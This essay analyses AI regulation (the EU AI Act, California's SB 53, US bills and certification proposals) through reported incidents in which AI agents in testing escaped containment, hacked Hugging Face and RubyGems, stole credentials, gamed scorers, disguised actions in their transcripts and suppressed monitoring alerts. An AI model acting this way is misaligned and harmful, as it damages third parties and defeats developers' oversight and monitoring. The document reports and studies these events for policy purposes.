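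Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they have just trained their models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedure, but not that the result is good evidence about risk.

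### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve companies' frameworks against a common standard of 65 criteria, based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Few of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, which is the figure a regulator would most want to compare.

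More recent grades apply to companies as a whole. Forkast, a trade publication, reported an expert panel's grades for "existential safety", meaning credible controls against large-scale or catastrophic misuse. No company scored above a C-. Anthropic, the overall leader, received a D+, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers complained of "moving goalposts" because leading companies had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause at certain danger levels.

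The criteria-based scores are easier to check because a reader can look for each item in the published framework. Letter grades depend more on the panel's judgment, though experts can take into account a broken promise that a checklist would miss. Neither method measures what a model does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade for existential safety, but Gray Swan's cheating rates for their models range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The grades and cheating rates cover different things, so both could be accurate, but a regulator should not treat a good framework rating as a substitute for testing the model.

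### What disclosure has exposed

Defenders of process obligations can reply that nobody would know about many of these flaws without disclosure. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had written down its argument and the evidence for it. If a developer had said only that its model was safe, reviewers would have had nothing to correct. Disclosure therefore has an advantage over the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law, at least when competent outsiders read the documents.

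The reply is too strong if it credits legal requirements with all of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, including that it trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted. METR's access was also voluntary. The cheating rates came from Gray Swan and the British institute, which ran their own tests and so did not need a developer's risk assessment.

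Voluntary candor is also hard to sustain. Anthropic's disclosures gave critics plenty of material, while a rival that published less would have attracted less criticism, even if its models were more dangerous. A legal duty can reduce this disadvantage by making every large developer publish, but only if it covers the details reviewers need. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a summary of Anthropic's survey would probably have given its conclusion without mentioning the missing answer.

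## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and the first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and test models, so it no longer has to depend on what developers choose to disclose. The Commission has also been able to fine developers since that date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists these powers, which come from Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act.

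| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | The documents are not enough to judge compliance, or officials are investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Before officials demand that a provider reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
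| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a company only if it neglected its duties, withheld or misstated information, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure that the Commission requested, not simply because its model misbehaved. Article 93 lets the Commission come close to setting a behavioral limit. If an evaluation found that an agent kept breaking out of its test environment, the Commission could require the provider to prevent this and fine it for failing to act. But this limit would apply to only one model, after evidence of danger had emerged.

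*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers unreleased models. Staffing is a more immediate constraint. The Next Web reported in late July that the unit with these powers had 36 people. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

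The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding.

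All the subjects Virkkunen listed are procedures. An official could learn from the answers that a company monitors its models, but not how often those models do something forbidden.

### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

Three weeks before the AI Office could enforce anything, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

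OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to agents but let the evaluation continue |
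| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the affected system, which wipes the message board, and resumes testing. Agents create a new board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

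The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that an internal team had seen in May. They fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests. Leveson's theory predicts this kind of failure when feedback reaches one level of a hierarchy and goes no further. Carlucci and colleagues had found no authority in public documents that could narrow an agent's deployment. OpenAI's remedies suggest that such authority was partly lacking in practice, because they include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

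OpenAI already had monitors that would probably have worked, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The monitors read a model's written reasoning and covered a significant majority of the work done by the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous, since the company had learned from the incident what to look for. A risk assessment that described the monitors accurately could still have misled readers unless it also listed where they were switched off.

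OpenAI found in a later test that ChatGPT's ordinary product safeguards, the instructions and software surrounding the model, could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As a crude estimate, the same reduction would have left seven of the 700 attacking agents. They might have achieved much less with so few collaborators, but they could still have broken a rule that counts a single unauthorized entry as a breach.

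OpenAI's training had made matters worse by sometimes rewarding agents after they exploited their environment to finish a task, which reinforced the habit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, calls this the report's most uncomfortable finding. A developer that assesses a model only shortly before release would find the habit late, if at all. In this case, such an assessment would have come after the damage.

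### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

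Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

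More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents would probably have learned nothing new from a legal prohibition on their conduct. To have an effect, it would have had to give OpenAI a stronger reason to contain them.

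In the investigators' data, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised. The disguises were small in scale and seemed intended to deceive the scorer, not people. But an inspector who requests activity logs under Article 91 might receive an inaccurate log even if no one at the company has altered it.

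The investigation had clear limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and left out both the earlier incidents and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's report or its investigation process. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its failures as problems it had since fixed. That account is still quite damaging to the company, which makes it more credible.

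The AI Office could go further, since it can compel answers and investigate without a company's permission. But even with over a thousand unredacted transcripts and help from OpenAI's staff, the investigators could cover only one week. Thirty-six officials would struggle to do similar work at several companies at once.

### Anthropic and RubyGems

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Sabin adds that Meta also reported a model hacking real systems before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU Code and Meta has not, so signing it evidently did not guarantee that a company would contain its tests. It is impossible to tell whether the Code reduced the risk, because there are only three companies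 and no count of the tests each one ran.

Even earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share software. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), RubyGems deleted over 500 malicious files and, starting on 12 May, accepted no new registrations for four days. The registry's staff noticed the attack at once, but its source became public only in September, when independent researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents.

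OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but said they used it only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. The researchers alleged more, including attempts to steal access keys. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes their claim that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. If that is true, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face incident, or found it and did not disclose it. Willison considers both explanations bad. A stricter reporting duty would help only with the second, because a company that cannot find an attack in its records needs better records before it can report anything.

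The RubyGems breach also suggests that a behavioral limit may not be easy to enforce, even when the victim has evidence. The victim's logs can show that somebody broke in without showing whose agent it was. In this case, finding out took four months and the help of a group of volunteers.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. It separately excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype "not intended for release". On a narrow reading, the Act therefore does not cover that model, regardless of what it did. This reading is supported by the recitals, under which the duties on general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market.

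Article 55 supports the broad reading because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act did not apply before release. The recitals also exempt a provider's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its next product, or whose model takes private data from strangers, might not qualify for this exemption.

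Neither reading is obviously right for all internal models. "Development" could refer only to the earlier stages of models that are now on the market, which would give the word a meaning without extending the duties to a prototype. A court may also hesitate to base a large fine on a recital when an article contains an express exclusion. But the narrow reading would leave a serious gap, because a company's most capable models may be the ones it uses internally, often with fewer safeguards. The EU legislature could close that gap more reliably than a court.

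The Act's research exclusion does not cover real-world testing. The fact that the agents reached real servers seems a weak reason to count OpenAI's tests as real-world testing, because the Act's definition concerns tests that a company deliberately conducts outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside.

GPT-5.6 Sol may give the Commission an easier case than the prototype. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) contrasts Sol with the "unreleased" model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market. Agents running Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of Sol's further use inside the company, without having to prove that the Act covers the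 prototype. OpenAI could answer that Sol's part in the breach was small, or that the test was research on a version without the usual safeguards.

The third argument concerns OpenAI's controls. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would let officials focus on why OpenAI had no monitors on a dangerous test. This argument does not entirely avoid the dispute, because the Act places duties on providers of particular models, and a general security lapse must concern at least one of those models.

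### What OpenAI had to report

Even if the Act applies, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a serious incident. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the harms for which the Code sets reporting deadlines, except serious cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion into a software company's servers does not clearly fit that definition. One could call the loss of private code serious harm to property, or argue that the theft of personal data infringed fundamental rights, but each argument depends on what the agents took.

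The Code covers an intrusion more clearly, but it is voluntary, so a non-signatory could insist on the Act's definition. Even a signatory might argue that the Code cannot extend the law to a model the Act excludes.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Herbosch considers the breach reportable, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Hennis writes for a training company that sells advice on such rules, so the argument deserves some caution, though there is real doubt about how the Act applies to unreleased models.

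A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly and report only the worst cases.

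If the RubyGems incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, a signatory has five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement. OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September, so the deadline would have passed by 17 September, a day before Euractiv published its story. OpenAI could argue that a four-day freeze on registrations was not serious, or that it had been unable to confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

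A provider that is unsure whether to report an incident risks little with the AI Office by reporting it. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Other authorities may still use what a company reveals, so a cautious lawyer might advise against reporting a doubtful case.

### From requests to investigations

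In October, Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had requested information on security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

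Stanciuc dates these requests to October, though the subjects Virkkunen named closely match those of the August requests. Because of the incidents, the AI Office had moved from general questions about safety to asking for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. The answer could influence both the Commission's authority and its priorities, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

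Lawyers continued to dispute the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation.

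This is reasonably fast for a regulator that had gained its powers four months earlier, but slow compared with the technology, since OpenAI released new models in November while the Commission was still establishing what the company's older ones had done in July. Opening a case would still leave the legal dispute unsettled, because the Commission would have to take a position on the research exclusion, and the companies could challenge that position in court.

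### Why California turned to older law

California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena explain why the hack was arguably not one. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth, deception of the developer, has several elements, each open to argument.

| Element | For coverage | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to cheat | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
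| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking ability, not deception or escape | The test did invite the models to attack software |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents coordinated an attack that no human directed | Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation strengthened the case on the first element by finding that some agents had disguised entries in their transcripts. The agents targeted a scorer rather than a person, but the scorer belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents, which supports the case on the last element. A prosecutor could now make a better argument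 for coverage, although the catastrophic risk requirement remains a serious obstacle.

This design has a practical flaw. A company must know whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it can tell whether it has to report, but officials need the report to investigate those questions. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws will have the same flaw when they take effect.

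On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance (a condition that endangers the public at large) by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order changes in how the company operates and to make it give up any profits from these practices.

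A public nuisance claim does not require a law on AI. The state has to persuade a court that OpenAI's conduct threatened the public, but it does not have to fit the breach into one of SB 53's categories. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings in May and June are good evidence that it was foreseeable, at least from the moment staff traced the alert to agents. It may be harder to show a danger to the general public, since the known victims were a few technology companies. Bonta argues that the same practices could put critical infrastructure at risk.

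The deception claim is connected to process obligations because laws such as SB 53 make companies publish statements about how they manage risk, and a state can then compare those statements with what happened. This gives companies another reason to promise little in those statements.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. Other companies had similar breaches, which makes the problem look less like one firm's carelessness but does not explain why OpenAI let a test continue after an alert. The suit also draws on the company's disclosures, including one in October that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

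Other states are relying on general powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and several others asked the company to preserve documents. Such demands can uncover evidence beyond what any AI law required OpenAI to publish.

### Four rules and one breach

The table compares how different kinds of rule would apply to the Hugging Face breach. Under the hypothetical ban, an AI agent must not enter a computer system without the system owner's authorization, and the developer is liable if its agent does so during an internal test.

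| Rule | Did it apply? | Could it have prevented the breach? | Would it have revealed it? | Could it punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties | Disputed for the prototype, more likely for GPT-5.6 Sol | Perhaps, if OpenAI's assessment had covered safeguards in internal tests | Yes, if it was a serious incident, but only once OpenAI knew | Uncertain, because the power to fine came later |
| SB 53 | To OpenAI, but probably not to this incident | Only if OpenAI had promised to monitor such tests and kept the promise | Probably not | Only if OpenAI broke its framework or misled the public |
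| Ban on unauthorized access by AI | Yes | Perhaps, by making containment more valuable to OpenAI | Not without a separate duty to report | Yes, with little argument over whether a breach occurred |
| Existing general law | Yes, though the state still has to prove its claims | It did not, although it was already in force | Not at first, but courts and subpoenas can compel evidence | Yes, through damages or court orders |

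OpenAI had several chances to prevent what happened. It could have run its monitors on the evaluation, stopped it after the June alert, or told the leaders in July what another team had seen in May. A process obligation could have required each of these steps, and would have been more useful than a ban to an engineer deciding what to do. But the company already had procedures, and they failed because of gaps in what they covered. A process obligation would have made a difference only if an official or auditor had asked before July which tests ran without monitors.

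A ban would have left OpenAI to find that gap itself. The value of a ban depends on how likely the company thought a breach was. If in June it had put the chance at 1% and faced a €15 million fine, the expected cost would have been €150,000, probably too little to delay an important test. After the 27 June alert, a reasonable estimate might have been 20%, which would have raised the expected cost to €3 million. A ban is therefore most useful when warnings reach the people who make the decisions, which did not happen at OpenAI.

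Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's security team noticed anything unusual, so a reporting duty on OpenAI could not have revealed it sooner. The duty was still valuable afterward, because Hugging Face could see what had happened on its servers but not why it had happened or what had gone wrong in May and June. RubyGems shows the limits of relying on victims even more clearly. A ban would have made OpenAI liable for any unauthorized entry in May, but nobody could have enforced it before September without knowing whose agents were involved.

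The RubyGems case would also depend on how a ban was worded. Anyone may register on a public platform, so using it might count as authorized access even if the purpose was unauthorized. The access at Hugging Face was almost certainly unauthorized, but it would be hard to decide how many times OpenAI broke the rule. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 servers in what was arguably a single attack. At $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $41 million if the legislature chose to count servers, about $700 million if it counted agents, and $1 million if it counted attacks.

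That question mostly does not arise under existing hacking laws, because they punish people who gain access intentionally. No one at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the company had tried to keep them off the internet. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to convict OpenAI of hacking, though Hugging Face could more plausibly sue it for negligence. A ban written for AI would have to hold the company responsible without requiring proof that an employee intended the break-in.

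EU fines could be far larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's 3% ceiling is €900 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August. OpenAI's duties had applied for almost a year by then, so it may have broken the law before the Commission could fine it. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything the company failed to do after that date. If RubyGems was a serious incident, the missing report in September might be easier to punish than the July attack.

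## Proposals to add required safety results

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that process obligations can be both too broad and too narrow. They are too broad when they impose a fixed procedure on products it does not suit. For example, a requirement that works for credit scoring in a bank may make no sense for moderating posts on a social network. They are too narrow when a risk appears that nobody listed. Reed and colleagues also think that compliance with the EU AI Act tends to become box-ticking, because an official can confirm that a test took place without judging whether it was any good.

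This criticism applies more to the Act's detailed rules for uses such as credit scoring than to Article 55, which is too general to be rigid. Article 55's bigger weakness is that it lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. Several proposals would keep the duties to assess and document risk but let a public body decide what those duties must achieve.

### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that regulation should become stricter gradually. One of their examples of a principle is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and adapt less well than principles.

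Schuett and colleagues propose that regulation start mostly with principles, plus rules where they are already practical. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers apply the principles, while the government urgently builds its own expertise. As safety practices mature, the regulator would probably turn more principles into rules.

The table below shows how a requirement to contain agents during tests might develop. The wording is invented, but the last row is based partly on the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach.

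| Stage | Requirement | What an official has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers must keep agents under control during tests. | Whether the developer's controls were adequate |
| More specific | Monitors must cover every test in which an agent could reach outside systems. | Which tests ran without monitors |
| Rule | Staff must pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert, unless they have shown the alert to be false. | When the alert came and when the test stopped |

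Each step makes a breach easier to prove, but all three requirements are still process obligations. Schuett and colleagues' scale measures how specific a rule is, not whether it requires a process or a result. One of their examples of a specific rule requires developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of outputs. That rule prescribes a method but does not limit what the model may do. Gradually tightening the rules therefore leads to a required result only if the regulator decides to add one.

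The proposal rests on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast; many safety practices are new; developers are best placed to improve those practices; developers' incentives differ from the public interest; regulators have limited expertise and information; regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules; and developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

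Most of them still look right, but some practices are no longer new. OpenAI already had monitors that would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack, so a rule on when to use such monitors seems overdue. Officials who know too little to write a rule probably also know too little to reliably judge how a developer interprets a principle.

The approach does not force the regulator to replace vague principles with strict rules, and companies that have built their procedures around a principle have a reason to resist a rule. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the regulator to either replace each principle with a rule or publicly explain why it has not.

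### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more direct way to stop developers from setting their own acceptance criterion. A public authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation the system must handle. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility.

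Their test builds on an existing method called RoMA. For a car's pedestrian detector, it works as follows:

1. Take a picture that the detector classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare.
2. For each copy, record how confident the detector is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if they don't, try to transform them so that they do.
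4. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Because the method uses near misses, it can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the test. It also works without access to the model's internals.

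Levy and Perl apply the scheme on paper to an automatic emergency braking system. They divide δ into a risk budget for different conditions:

*P*(total) ≈ Σ ω*ᵢ* × *P*(failure | ε*ᵢ*) ≤ δ

Here ω*ᵢ* is how often the car meets condition *i*, and *P*(failure | ε*ᵢ*) is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose the authority allows one failure in 10,000 detections. The numbers below are invented.

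| Condition | Share of detections | Failures per 10,000 in that condition | Contribution per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary sensor noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.75 |

The system passes, but it would fail if scratched lenses turned out to affect 3% of detections, because their contribution would rise to 0.60 and the total to 1.15. Whoever estimates how often each condition occurs therefore has almost as much influence on the result as whoever sets δ.

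For the braking system, Levy and Perl use the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. For a margin *t* and an accepted chance of error α, it is

*n* = ln(1/α) / (2*t*²).

With a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take roughly 73,000 years to test at a million a second. The logic behind the rule of three would require only about 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, but that understates the problem, because the method as they describe it could not certify their own example.

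They also leave general-purpose models as an open problem. When researchers added random typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close, and in one comparison the method put a model's robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 17 times as large as a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

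Small variations in wording are worth testing. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes. However, RoMA measures random variation, not deliberate attacks, and a certificate covers only the range of inputs that the authority chose. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks, and a test that only slightly reworded possible tasks would not have included these.

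Separating the two decisions is probably the most useful part of the proposal for general-purpose AI. The public chooses the number, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and show that the certificate was wrong. An official cannot refute a provider's risk assessment that way if the provider only calls the risk "moderate".

### As good as a human

Many tasks have no agreed measure of failure. Reed and colleagues suggest that the most workable standard for these is for an AI system to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Professionals could then judge an AI system's work as they judge one another's, and give evidence in court. Britain already has a version of this standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

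Reed and colleagues would also extend regulation to AI suppliers, either through contracts that regulated firms must sign with them or through direct supervision. A bank that uses an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does, but the model's developer may know about weaknesses that the bank does not. The proposal would also replace most after-the-fact reviews with oversight while the agent is running, probably with the help of supervisory AI. Microsoft funded the research, though stricter rules for AI suppliers would do little to benefit the company.

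A human benchmark works well for unauthorized entry, because a careful employee would not break into another company's servers, but it works less well for the combined behavior of many agents. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.1% chance of serious misconduct in a given year. The employer can expect about one case a year. If 1,000 copies of an agent have the same individual risk but always act alike, there is a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 misbehave together, and otherwise none do. The average number of cases is the same, but the second pattern is much more dangerous. Reed and colleagues list correlated behavior among agents as a new systemic risk, so the standard would need a separate rule for it.

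They also describe how a requirement to achieve a result can weaken in practice. European data protection law holds organizations responsible for outcomes. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected this defense. Once a regulator publishes guidance, however, organizations that follow it often face lighter consequences when they fail, and a duty that seemed absolute becomes closer to due diligence. A regulator that sets a maximum failure rate for AI could weaken that limit in the same way by excusing every developer that followed the recommended procedure.

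### Approval before release

Congress is considering more forceful proposals that would let the government keep dangerous models off the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as they stood on 4 December. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

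| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for release | The regulator's approval | No general approval, though the government can block a model | Meeting government safety standards, and no order from the Commerce Secretary blocking release |
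| Who tests the model | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The regulator, when it approves or refuses a model | Mostly the developer, because there are no binding federal safety standards | The government |

The proposals differ in how they treat state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft described in September would have combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By contrast, Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office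 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would reverse the EU's default, which lets a provider release a model unless officials intervene. Under a licensing system, a developer that submits weak evidence has to wait, and losing money during the delay gives it a reason to produce better evidence.

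But a license is only as good as the criteria for granting it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. When the criteria are unspecified, a developer whose model is refused cannot tell what to fix, and the public cannot tell whether a model was approved because it is safe or because its developer has good political connections.

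Another weakness is that developers can apply repeatedly. If each unsafe version of a model has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests, a developer that submits seven has about a 52% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9^7). The regulator would have to take earlier failures into account when judging a new version.

A rule that applies only at release also cannot prevent damage during development. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The SAFE AI Act would handle such cases better because evaluators would also test models before internal use. Even these tests might not have prevented the attack, which happened during an evaluation. The government would also need safety standards for the tests themselves.

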